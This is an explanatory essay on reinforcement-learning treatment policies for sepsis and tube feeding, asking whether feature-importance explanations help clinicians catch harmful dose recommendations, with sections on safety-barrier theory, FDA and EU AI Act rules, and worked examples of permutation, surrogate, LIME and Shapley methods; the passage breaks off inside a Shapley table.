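# Do feature-importance explanations help clinicians catch harmful advice from learned treatment policies?

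## Learned treatment policies and the clinician's final decision

A learned treatment policy is a rule, derived by computer from past patients' records, that recommends a treatment based on a patient's current condition. The recommendation might be a drug dose or a feeding target. Researchers usually derive these rules with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning for sequences of decisions whose effects show only later. Some policies control a device directly, but when a policy only advises, a clinician (a doctor, nurse or pharmacist) sees the recommendation and makes or carries out the final decision.

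*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known example, the AI Clinician, which was built for intensive care. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors support the circulation with intravenous fluid and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too little of either can leave the organs short of blood, and excess fluid can collect in the lungs. Guidelines give doses for patients in general, but how much a particular patient needs at a particular hour remains uncertain.

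### From hospital records to a recommended dose

The AI Clinician was trained on records of 17,083 admissions with sepsis from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care stays at a Boston teaching hospital. It was tested on a second database, with 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive care units across the United States.

Komorowski and colleagues divided up to 72 hours of each stay, around the onset of sepsis, into four-hour steps. For each step they extracted 48 features, which are inputs such as age, blood pressure, laboratory values and the fluid already given. A clustering algorithm sorted all the steps into 750 groups with similar features. A patient's group at a given step is their *state*. The policy receives only this state, so two patients in the same group get the same recommendation, whatever happened to them earlier.

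An *action* is a pair of doses for the next four hours. Each drug has five levels, one for no treatment and one for each quartile of the doses doctors had given, which makes 25 possible actions.

| Level | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) | Fluid (mL per 4 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.001–0.08 | 1–50 |
| 3 | 0.08–0.22 | 50–180 |
| 4 | 0.22–0.45 | 180–530 |
| 5 | above 0.45 | above 530 |

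The *reward* is the number that the algorithm is designed to maximize. Here it is either +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days or −100 if the patient has died.

Counting how often each state followed each combination of state and action gives a table of probabilities, and from that table the algorithm computes *Q-values*. A Q-value estimates the long-run outcome of giving one treatment now and following the policy afterwards:

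Q(s, a) = average over possible next states s′ of [ r(s′) + γ · V(s′) ]

Here s is the current state, a is the action, r(s′) is the reward on reaching the next state, and V(s′) is the value of continuing under the policy from there. The discount factor γ, set at 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. If an action led straight to the end of the stay and nine in ten patients survived, its Q-value would be 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80. The algorithm starts from a random policy, computes the Q-values, switches every state to its highest-valued action, and repeats until the policy stops changing. The finished *policy* lists the action with the largest Q-value for each state.

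On the test records, this policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. Patients had received vasopressors 17% of the time and would have received them 30% of the time under the policy.

### How harmful recommendations arise

A recommendation is sound if following it would be acceptable care for this patient, and harmful otherwise. The procedure above does not distinguish the two, because it recommends the treatment with the largest Q-value in each state, and a Q-value can be the largest either because the treatment is good or because the estimate is too high.

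Estimates are most likely to be wrong for treatments that doctors rarely tried. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and looked for states where its advice was both unusual and aggressive. One patient was a woman recovering well from coronary bypass surgery. Her measurements were mostly normal, and her doctors had almost stopped fluids and vasopressors. Her state occurred 632 times in the training records. The most common treatment, given 161 times, was no vasopressor and 30 mL of fluid, about enough to keep a drip line open. The policy recommended 848 mL of fluid and a vasopressor at 0.13 micrograms per kg per minute. Doctors had chosen that combination only 6 times, and the policy favored it because all 6 patients survived, whereas 13 of the 161 patients on the most common treatment died. But even if the rare treatment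 killed 39% of such patients, six in a row would survive about one time in twenty. The woman's notes mentioned signs of fluid in her lungs, which the recommended dose would probably have made worse.

Komorowski and colleagues had foreseen part of this problem and excluded actions seen fewer than five times, but an action seen six times would still be allowed. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) later replied to critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched the policy's choice. But in the 100 states where the match was rarest, Ji and colleagues counted an average of 6.4 examples of the recommended action, and those states made up 26% of the training data. Doctors usually gave no vasopressor in 99 of them, while the policy recommended one in 87.

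Later policies often replace the table with a neural network, which returns a Q-value even for treatments that no patient in the records received. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) explains that these values tend to be too high. One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the Q-values of treatments with little support in the data. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *DeepEN*, for a policy that sets the calories, protein and water in tube feeding for intensive care patients. Only 51 of the 64 possible combinations occurred in the data.

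A second problem, which such a penalty does not address, is that doctors treat sicker patients more heavily. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained sepsis policies on the same Boston database and found that these tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the worst organ failure. A doctor who followed this advice would withhold fluid and vasopressors from the patients closest to death. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway. Heavy treatment therefore had a low Q-value, and there were no untreated patients of equal severity to show how much worse the alternative was.

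Statisticians handle such confounding by comparing patients of equal severity, but this works only if the records contain whatever made one patient sicker than another, and often they do not. Ji and colleagues describe a man who collapsed and turned out to have advanced lung cancer. He died, yet the model predicted 90-day survival in all five simulations under a policy of restricted fluid and vasopressors. The model's features did not include the tumour, which no dose of either treatment could treat. No statistical test can confirm that a dataset includes every such fact, and Gottesman and colleagues leave that judgement to people who know the disease.

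The reward is another source of trouble because the algorithm optimises nothing else. The AI Clinician's reward counts survival at 90 days and ignores blood pressure, kidney damage and discomfort. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues built their own version and showed a patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while the policy advised no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this was a different model, trained on a smaller and sicker group, and that one hand-picked patient proves little. They also defended the reward on the grounds that trials have found that pursuing short-term targets such as blood pressure can worsen survival. Their reply rules out the example as evidence about the original system, but a policy rewarded only for survival could still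 neglect something a clinician would treat at once.

The choice of time step matters. Within a four-hour step, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and a vasopressor can restore it, so the averaged record shows normal pressure alongside a vasopressor. This may help explain why, in simulations by Ji and colleagues, 53% of the patients who survived and left intensive care were still on vasopressors when they left, compared with 5% in the training records. Policies are also sensitive to how patients are grouped. When Gottesman and colleagues reran one clustering algorithm with 100 groups from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, found by formal checking that one trained policy relied mainly on earlier doses and much less on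 the patient's changing condition.

### Judging a policy from other people's decisions

Trying an unproven policy on patients would be dangerous, so researchers estimate its results from records of what doctors did, a procedure called off-policy evaluation. The usual method, importance sampling, gives each past patient a weight:

w = product over all steps of [ probability that the policy picks the recorded treatment ÷ probability that doctors picked it ]

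Patients whose treatment resembled the policy's advice receive large weights. A policy that recommends only one action at each step gives every other action probability zero, so one mismatch anywhere in the stay reduces the patient's weight to zero. Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 test patients, and on average only 25 of them had a weight above zero. These patients also had unusually short stays, at 3.7 steps compared with a typical 13.

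Komorowski and colleagues softened the AI Clinician's policy so that it took the recommended action 99% of the time. This let patients whose treatment differed from the recommendation keep a small weight in the estimate. They built 500 versions and kept the one with the best lower bound on its estimated value. On a scale from −100 to +100, its median estimated value on the test records was 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors.

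Researchers disagree about how much that gap means. Jeter and colleagues noticed that in most of the 500 versions, a policy of giving no drugs also scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues answered that the method evaluates a no-drug policy using only patients who received no drugs, and these are the healthiest. They added that their own policy recommends more vasopressor than doctors give, so the same bias cannot explain its score. Their explanation is convincing for the no-drug policy, but it also implies that this kind of estimate can rank an obviously bad policy above real doctors.

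The 2018 paper's second piece of evidence was that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues had already plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses for a policy of their own, for random doses and for no treatment. In all three cases, mortality was lowest where the gap was small. Very sick patients get large doses, and most of the dose levels are close to zero, so for almost any policy the gap mostly reflects how ill the patient was.

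The records may also contain less to learn from than the method assumes. In *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) trained models on 33,779 intensive care patients to predict the severity of their sepsis 6 to 18 hours later. The models did almost equally well with and without data on the treatments given in between. The differences between doctors' doses may have been too small to change the outcome measurably, in which case a dataset like this one holds little evidence about which dose is better. Alternatively, the models may have failed to use the treatment data, which Park and colleagues cannot rule out.

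### What the clinician sees and decides

At minimum, the recommendation is a pair of doses for the next few hours, and interfaces add context to it. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) designed the AI Clinician Explorer, a screen that lets a clinician follow a patient's course over time next to the recommendations. Interfaces also commonly show feature importance, a number for each feature that measures how much it contributed to the policy's output. The 2018 paper included feature-importance charts for the policy as a whole, and Jeter and colleagues disputed their meaning.

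Because a clinician can accept, change, delay or ignore a suggested dose, Zhao (2026) argues in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that researchers should evaluate the joint policy of human and machine. According to the trial database MedPath, doctors in a planned bedside study of the AI Clinician will record whether the suggested dose looks appropriate, too high or too low, whether they will change their prescription because of it, and whether they would step in if a machine were about to give the dose automatically. The last answer is the most relevant to safety because it shows whether the doctor would stop a dose that would otherwise be given.

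Doctors know about things the policy has no information on, such as a tumour, an operation the day before, or the family's wish for comfort care. But unless somebody shows them, they do not know which of the 750 states the patient was assigned to, or that the number on the screen is based on six past patients.

### Use and testing at the end of 2026

Most learned treatment policies have never been used to advise on a current patient's care. In a September 2026 review, Zhao found mostly retrospective studies and few prospective evaluations. Randomised testing is more common for phone-based coaching and reminders, where a bad recommendation does little harm. Evaluation in intensive care is still typically retrospective, as it was in 2018. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) lists many sepsis policies as "Retrospective evaluation only".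 The sepsis policy in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (April 2026) was also not used in real time, and it leaves treatment decisions to clinicians. In *Delphi*, Tao, Qin and colleagues (2026) had eight intensive care physicians rate their policy's recommendations blind against the treatments doctors had given, again using past cases.

The AI Clinician has moved slowly towards bedside use. In 2019 its developers called it "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients as a medical device. Imperial College London then planned two studies. The first, according to its protocol, is an observational study in four intensive care units that tests whether the software runs reliably. It runs in shadow mode, in which off-duty doctors review the recommendations and care is unaffected. The second, *AI Clinician XP2*, is to run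 the system in real time on bedside computers in four units, with a total of 64 doctors and patients taking part. It is meant to show that this is feasible before a large randomised trial tests whether patients do better.

The public registers leave the progress of both studies unclear. XP2's entry describes the shadow-mode study as finished, but that study's own entry still listed it as enrolling in April 2026. XP2 was due to run from February to June 2023. One copy of its entry, last updated on the planned start date, lists its status as unknown. Another copy still listed it as "not yet enrolling" in February 2026.

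## The argument that explanations protect patients

Designers who display feature importance expect it to help clinicians recognise harmful recommendations. A clinician who sees which measurements influenced a recommendation should notice when it makes no medical sense.

### Who holds the view, and why

Clinicians have asked for this information. For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The interviewers described an imaginary tool that contradicted the clinician's impression of a patient, and asked what the clinician would want to know. In the intensive care version, an alarm warned of imminent cardiac arrest in a patient whose heart had given no cause for worry. In the emergency version, a patient who looked well received a high-risk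 score.

All ten clinicians interviewed by Tonekaboni and colleagues thought that knowing what drove a prediction was essential for deciding whether to order more tests, go back to the bedside or intervene. Four of them spoke of "the variables that have derived the decision of the model". One senior emergency doctor said that if the model departed from the clinical protocol and nobody knew why, "we are going to be nervous". The researchers concluded that feature importance lets clinicians compare the model's decision with their own judgement, especially when the two disagree.

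Abdul Rahman, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Empowering Clinicians with Medical Decision Transformers*, apply the same idea to treatment. Their sepsis policy is a neural network that takes in the patient's course so far and targets for the patient's next condition, then recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. Heatmaps show how much each input counted at each earlier time step. If the policy relies on clinically irrelevant features, they write, this "signals to clinicians that the recommendation may be unsound". In the one patient they use as an example, the second and third time steps counted most, as did the target for liver function. They do not discuss whether a doctor should find that pattern reassuring or alarming, and their experiments compare estimated patient outcomes, not clinicians' decisions.

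The interviews are evidence of what clinicians want, not of what helps them. Nobody in the Toronto study had to choose a treatment with and without an explanation. The ten clinicians interviewed already knew about machine learning, and some questions were leading, such as whether the top measurements driving a prediction would be useful. Tonekaboni and colleagues also warn that answers about prediction tools may not apply to reinforcement learning.

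### Safety barriers

These designers hope to build what engineers who work with dangerous plants call a safety barrier. *Safety barriers* (Sklet, 2006) reviews how the nuclear, chemical and offshore oil industries use the term and defines safety barriers as means "planned to prevent, control, or mitigate undesired events or accidents". On an oil platform, a valve that closes off a leaking pipe is a barrier, and so is a second worker who checks a newly assembled joint.

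A barrier has to act on the accident directly. Sklet separates barriers from *risk-influencing factors*, which only make a barrier work better or worse. For example, the second worker's check is a barrier, and that worker's competence is a risk-influencing factor. Without this distinction, almost anything that improves safety would count as a barrier.

Barriers that have to respond to an event generally consist of a sensor, a decision and an action. With treatment advice, the clinician notices that something is wrong, judges the dose to be harmful and prescribes something else, so the barrier is the clinician's review. A feature-importance chart cannot stop a dose, so it is at most what Sklet calls a *barrier element*, a component that is not sufficient by itself. Its value for safety depends on how it changes what the review catches. It also resembles the *symbolic barriers* that Sklet takes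 from the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, such as signs and signals, which work only if somebody interprets them and which people can disregard.

Engineers judge a barrier partly by how often it fails when needed, a figure they call the probability of failure on demand. For the review of treatment advice it would be:

probability of failure on demand = harmful recommendations accepted ÷ harmful recommendations made

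Industrial standards grade automatic safety systems by this number. A system in the lowest grade fails between 1 time in 100 and 1 time in 10, and one in the highest grade fails less than 1 time in 10,000. Doctors would not be expected to meet the highest grade, but the formula shows what a study has to count. Its denominator contains only harmful recommendations, so a study in which all the advice is sound cannot measure the barrier.

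A barrier's performance depends on more than its reliability. In Sklet's example, the reliability of gas detectors is the chance that they give a signal when gas reaches them, while their effectiveness also depends on how many there are and where they are placed. A reliable detector in the wrong room may still miss leaks. Similarly, a chart can correctly show the importance of 48 features and reveal nothing about an error that originates elsewhere. Response time also matters, because a review that ends after the nurse has started the infusion is too late to prevent the dose.

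Engineers also ask whether a barrier fails together with the thing it guards against. One requirement in Sklet's review is that a single cause must not disable two barriers, and some standards make independence part of the definition of a protective layer. A backup pump that shares a power supply with the main pump is no help in a power cut. Feature importance has a similar weakness because software computes it from the same policy and record as the recommendation. If the record omits a tumour, the recommended dose does not account for it and the feature-importance chart does not show it. A doctor who has seen the scan is an independent check on the policy, but becomes less independent the more they judge the dose by the chart.

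Finally, a barrier can act when nothing is wrong. Engineers call this a *spurious trip*, and in a factory it interrupts production. In a hospital, a spurious trip happens when a clinician rejects a sound recommendation, and how much this harms the patient depends on how good the clinician's alternative is.

### The four premises

The designers' hope can now be put as an argument. Its conclusion is that feature importance makes the clinician's review a better barrier against harmful recommendations. It needs four premises:

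1. The explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what the policy in fact used.
2. The explanation looks different when the recommendation is harmful.
3. The clinician reads the explanation and understands it.
4. The clinician then rejects harmful advice without rejecting more sound advice.

If the first premise is false, the chart might highlight lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, when the policy's recommendation depended mostly on earlier doses. The doctor would then be checking reasons that didn't produce the recommendation. An unfaithful chart might still help by making the doctor pause, but any other prompt to pause would work just as well.

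Much of the argument depends on the second premise, which its supporters rarely defend. Abdul Rahman and colleagues assume that clinicians can recognize an unsound recommendation by the irrelevant features behind it. This is plausible for some errors. If a vasopressor dose depended mainly on the patient's bed number, any doctor would be suspicious. But the policies that advised minimal treatment for the sickest patients could have done so because of those patients' organ failure. Organ failure is a highly relevant feature, so the chart would look sensible even though the advice was dangerous.

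Tonekaboni and colleagues propose a test of explanations, "consistency", that comes close to this premise. A consistent explanation changes noticeably when the model's prediction changes, and stays the same under changes in the model's design that have no clinical meaning. But this test concerns how the explanation relates to the model's output, whereas the argument depends on how it relates to whether the output is right. If a policy recommends a litre of fluid for two patients, the fluid can save one and harm the other, yet a consistent explanation need not differ between them because the recommendation is the same.

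The third premise is that clinicians have time to look at the feature-importance chart before deciding and know what its numbers mean. A high importance for blood pressure, for instance, does not mean that the blood pressure is abnormal or that treating it will help. Tonekaboni and colleagues found that feature importance appealed to intensive care doctors with little time to act, while some other kinds of explanation, such as examples of similar patients, did not. This gives the premise some support, but doctors who find a chart appealing may still misread it during a busy shift.

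The fourth premise requires clinicians both to reject harmful advice and to accept sound advice, because either is easy to do alone. A clinician could block all harmful advice by rejecting every recommendation, which would make the policy useless, or keep all sound advice by accepting every recommendation. The argument therefore requires clinicians to get better at telling harmful advice from sound advice.

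Some of the Toronto clinicians' comments suggest instead that explanations increase reliance on a tool. A junior intensive care doctor said that an unexplained number would carry less weight in a decision than one whose origin the doctor understood. This gives no reason to expect reliance to increase only when the tool is right. The clinicians also valued explanations as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues, which is useful but does not require the explanation to expose errors.

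The argument requires all four premises to hold, so moderate doubts about each one compound. If each premise held in 80% of the cases where the earlier ones held, explanations would stop clinicians from accepting 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, of the harmful recommendations they would have accepted without one. That benefit would be well worth adding a chart, as long as the chart does not also persuade clinicians to accept harmful advice they would otherwise have rejected.

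### Better decisions on average and better protection

Getting clinicians to accept more advice is different from helping them catch harmful advice, as an invented example shows. A policy makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are harmful and 900 are sound. Without an explanation, clinicians accept 30% of the harmful ones and 70% of the sound ones. Explanation A raises both rates by 10 percentage points. Explanation B lowers the acceptance rate for harmful recommendations to 15% and doesn't change the rate for sound ones.

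| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful recommendations accepted (of 100) | 30 | 40 | 15 |
| Sound recommendations rejected (of 900) | 270 | 180 | 270 |
| Correct decisions (of 1,000) | 700 | 780 | 715 |
| Recommendations accepted (of 1,000) | 660 | 760 | 645 |
| Probability of failure on demand | 30% | 40% | 15% |

Clinicians accept the most recommendations with explanation A. They also make the most correct decisions with it, because sound recommendations outnumber harmful ones nine to one. A researcher who measured either of these would choose A, and one who measured only acceptance would rank B below no explanation. Yet only B helps clinicians catch harmful recommendations. Compared with no explanation, B halves the number of harmful recommendations they accept, while A increases it by a third.

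Explanation A may still be better than no explanation for patients as a group. It leads clinicians to accept 90 more sound recommendations and 10 more harmful ones, so average care improves if accepting a harmful recommendation does less than nine times as much damage as accepting a sound one does good. That could well be true when the harmful recommendation is a slightly wrong feeding target, but it is harder to believe when it is a vasopressor dose that could kill. In both cases, the argument for A depends on the policy's advice being good most of the time. A hospital that installed A to protect patients from the policy's mistakes would have left them less protected.

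A third explanation could halve both acceptance rates, perhaps by making every recommendation look doubtful. Clinicians would accept 15 harmful recommendations, as with B, but reject 585 sound ones. Its probability of failure on demand would look excellent despite those rejections, so a study also has to report how clinicians respond to sound advice. These rates are made up, but experiments with clinicians have measured real ones.

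### The right to skip regulation in the United States

American law turns the clinician's ability to check advice into a reason for leaving software unregulated. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, and software that recommends treatment can be a device. In 2016, Congress removed some of this software from the definition. To qualify, a product has to meet four criteria:

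1. It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" of the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion summarizes the argument. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document issued on January 29, explains how the agency interprets the criteria. It recommends that developers state the intended users and patients, identify the inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and flag problems such as missing data.

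Feature importance can help a product qualify as non-device software. One of the FDA's examples is software, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails the fourth criterion because the developer does not adequately disclose the inputs, gives too little detail about the data, and offers no information on "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". The FDA concludes that a clinician could not review the advice independently, which makes the software a device.

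Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the statute behind the guidance has not changed. But the FDA revised how it applies the criteria, and three of the revisions matter for treatment policies.

The first change concerns software that gives a single answer. The FDA reads the third criterion as covering software that offers options rather than a specific directive. It now says it will not enforce device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria, as with a tool that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. A learned treatment policy also gives one answer, but it does so by picking the dose with the largest Q-value, and several nearby doses may be just as appropriate. Such a policy therefore probably would not benefit from the change.

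Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the second revision moved the FDA's limit on time-critical software from the third criterion to the fourth without changing the agency's overall approach. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, the January 6 version still had a trace of the old wording under the third criterion, which the FDA corrected in the January 29 version. The FDA now explicitly bases the limit on the concern that a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice in an emergency. Covington notes that the agency has still not defined when a decision counts as time-critical.

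In the FDA's examples, software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm is a device, while software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several options for intravenous fluid can be exempt. A policy that sets vasopressor doses for a patient in septic shock looks much more like the sepsis alarm. It may also fail the first criterion, because the FDA treats hourly heart rate and oxygen readings as a pattern. The best-known treatment policies would therefore probably need FDA oversight, however good their explanations were.

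The third revision adds wording about automation to the fourth criterion. When the FDA decides whether clinicians can review a recommendation independently, it now considers how automated the software is as well as how urgent the decision is. It cites *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. A clinician with this bias may follow wrong advice or fail to act because no advice appeared. The FDA thus accepts that a clinician can have an explanation on the screen and still not use it, at least under time pressure.

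For slower decisions, a developer can meet the fourth criterion by supplying the right information. The FDA says developers may need usability testing "in some cases". It also asks them to describe validation results, but these concern the algorithm's performance. The guidance does not require developers to show clinicians harmful recommendations and count how many they reject, so explanations A and B would qualify equally well. Software that fails the criteria is subject to the ordinary rules for devices, which the guidance does not cover.

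### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses the same argument for a different purpose, which is to impose duties on the providers of high-risk AI systems, including many medical devices. Among other safeguards, providers must make it possible for clinicians to oversee these systems.

Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, to detect anomalies and unexpected performance, to remain aware of automation bias, to interpret the output correctly, and to disregard or override it. These abilities closely match the third premise and part of the fourth. Neither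 article prescribes feature importance or any other particular kind of explanation.

Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in them. This does little for the safety argument because the patient receives the explanation after the decision, too late to prevent harm, though it may help them contest what happened. The right also covers only systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes emergency triage. A treatment policy would normally count as high-risk under Annex I instead, as a medical device.

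Hospitals cannot yet count on any of this. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the requirements for high-risk systems, which include Articles 13 and 14, now apply from these dates:

- December 2, 2027, for systems listed in Annex III
- August 2, 2028, for products such as medical devices

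These requirements don't apply to a system put on the market before the date set for it, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed provisions, so it appears to take effect on the Act's general start date, August 2, 2026. But the postponed provisions include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and it is unclear how useful the right can be before those rules take effect.

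The duties for medical devices may also shrink. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) explains that the amended Act limits certain requirements where the law on medical devices already gives equal or better protection. The European Commission has until August 2, 2027, to settle the details.

Like the FDA's fourth criterion, Articles 13 and 14 are about what clinicians are able to do. Neither sets a minimum share of harmful recommendations that reviewers must catch, or requires providers to measure the share they do catch. A doctor can know about automation bias, have an override button and still accept the wrong dose. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the legal consequences of naming the bias in the Act and conclude that effective safeguards will depend on more experiments with people using AI. *EU AI Act Human Oversight*, an unofficial compliance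 guide, advises reviewers to look for explanation tools that the provider has tested with the people who will oversee the system. Such a test would go further than the wording of the articles, but it would mainly show whether clinicians understand the explanation. The provider would still need to measure whether they reject more of the harmful advice.

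## How feature importance is computed for a treatment policy

Developers mostly use permutation importance, surrogate models, LIME or Shapley values to compute feature importance, and these methods can give different numbers for the same recommendation.

*Global* importance describes a policy's behaviour over many patients, which helps developers find faults. *Local* importance describes one recommendation for one patient, which is what a doctor needs at the bedside. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains that developers can build a global picture from local values, for example by averaging their sizes over many patients. They cannot recover the local values from that average.

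A toy policy makes the methods easier to compare. It recommends no vasopressor if blood pressure is normal, 0.1 micrograms per kg per minute if blood pressure is low, and 0.2 if blood pressure is low and lactate is high.

| Recommended vasopressor | Normal lactate | High lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blood pressure | 0 | 0 |
| Low blood pressure | 0.1 | 0.2 |

### Permutation importance

To measure the permutation importance of blood pressure, software shuffles the blood pressure values among patients, so each patient gets someone else's value but keeps their other data. It then runs the policy again and measures how much the recommendations change. A large change means the policy depends heavily on blood pressure.

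Suppose the four combinations in the table are equally common. Shuffling blood pressure gives about half the patients a different value, which changes their dose by 0.1 if their lactate is normal and by 0.2 if it is high. The average change over all patients is 0.075. Shuffling lactate also gives about half the patients a different value, but this changes the dose only in those with low blood pressure, by 0.1, so the average change is 0.025.

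These numbers depend on which patients the developer includes. On a ward where every patient has low blood pressure, shuffling their readings changes nothing, so blood pressure gets an importance of zero even though low blood pressure is why they all receive the drug.

Gross used permutation to check a finding that one sepsis policy relied mainly on earlier doses. The fluid given in the previous four hours ranked first in 93.4% of patient states. Gross had first found the pattern by *feature pruning*, which sets all of a neural network's connections from one input to zero. After pruning each feature in turn, Gross calculated how much the survival probability changed in a mathematical model of sepsis care. Pruning therefore measured a feature's effect on simulated patients' survival, rather than on the policy's choices as permutation did.

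### Surrogate models

A surrogate model is a simpler model that learns to imitate the policy. The developer runs the policy on many patients, trains the surrogate to predict the policy's recommendations from the features, and then computes feature importance for the surrogate.

The AI Clinician's global feature-importance charts came from random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. For each drug, one forest learned to predict whether doctors gave it, and another whether the policy recommended it. The forests predicted only yes or no, so they treated a trace of vasopressor the same as a very large dose.

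These charts also didn't show whether a feature led to more treatment or less. Jeter and colleagues imagined a policy that withdrew treatment from patients with many chronic illnesses. A chart would rank those illnesses as important, but a doctor could not tell from it that they led to less treatment. Komorowski and colleagues replied that they wanted to know which features led to a decision, whichever way it went. They agreed that the charts could not explain the advice for an individual patient.

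A surrogate model can show the importance only of the inputs it was given. For the tube-feeding policy DeepEN, Tan and colleagues trained separate surrogate forests for calories, protein and water, then computed permutation importance for each. Body weight and time since feeding began ranked highest for both doctors and the policy, and the policy also relied on signs of organ function such as urine output. Tan and colleagues concluded that the policy responds to the patient's physiology rather than following a fixed dosing habit. But they had left previous feeding doses out of the forests because these predict the next dose too easily. The policy itself did receive those doses, and if it relied on them as heavily as Gross's sepsis policy did, the importance scores could not have shown it.

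The AI Clinician Explorer uses surrogates for a different purpose, to predict whether a patient belongs to a given state. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* reports that the tool's designers trained one classifier for each of the 750 patient states using XGBoost, a method that adds decision trees one at a time so that each corrects the errors of those before it. They computed Shapley values for the classifiers and, in their study with intensive care clinicians, displayed the five features that contributed most.

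This chart explains why the patient belongs to a particular state, but not why the policy recommends a particular dose in that state. If someone swapped the recommended doses of two states, every chart would stay the same. The designers chose this approach partly because explanation methods made for reinforcement learning generally needed either a differently trained policy or an accurate model of how patients respond to treatment, and the designers had neither. The state also determines the dose, so the chart does describe one step of the calculation. But the errors described earlier, such as a high Q-value based on six survivors, arise in the other step, choosing a dose for each state.

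### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which builds a surrogate around a single case. For a treatment policy, the software would:

1. make many altered copies of the patient's record
2. run the policy on each copy
3. fit a linear model, which is a weighted sum of a few features, to the recommendations, giving more weight to copies that resemble the patient
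4. report the features with the largest coefficients as the most important

Under the toy policy, a patient with low blood pressure and high lactate has only four possible copies: an exact one, one with normal blood pressure, one with normal lactate, and one with both normal. If all four count equally, the best-fitting coefficients are 0.15 for low blood pressure and 0.05 for high lactate. If the exact copy has a weight of 4, each copy with one change a weight of 2, and the copy with both changed a weight of 1, the coefficients become 0.167 and 0.067. The user has to choose how quickly the weights fall with distance, and no medical fact determines that choice.

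With more features, the software can try only a random sample of copies, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty in the result. With a policy like the AI Clinician, small changes to a record usually leave the patient in the same state, so if all the copies are close to the original, the policy recommends the same dose for each and every coefficient is zero.

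### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the method with a parliament of 100 members, in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. No party has a majority alone, but any two have one together, so the small party turns a losing group into a winning one as often as each large party does. Each party's Shapley value is therefore one third.

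For a policy, the features are the players and the output is the payoff. The Shapley value of feature *i* is:

φᵢ = sum over all sets C of other features of [ |C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(C and i) − v(C) ]

Here n is the number of features, |C| is the number in the set C, and v(C) is the output when only the features in C are known. The second bracket is the amount that feature i adds to the output when the features in C are already known. The first bracket is the share of all orders of the features in which exactly those in C come before i. The formula thus gives the average amount that feature i adds over all orders.

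The toy policy has two features and therefore two orders. For the patient with low blood pressure and high lactate, with a reference output of zero, the calculation is:

| Order | Blood pressure adds | Lactate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure, then lactate | 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
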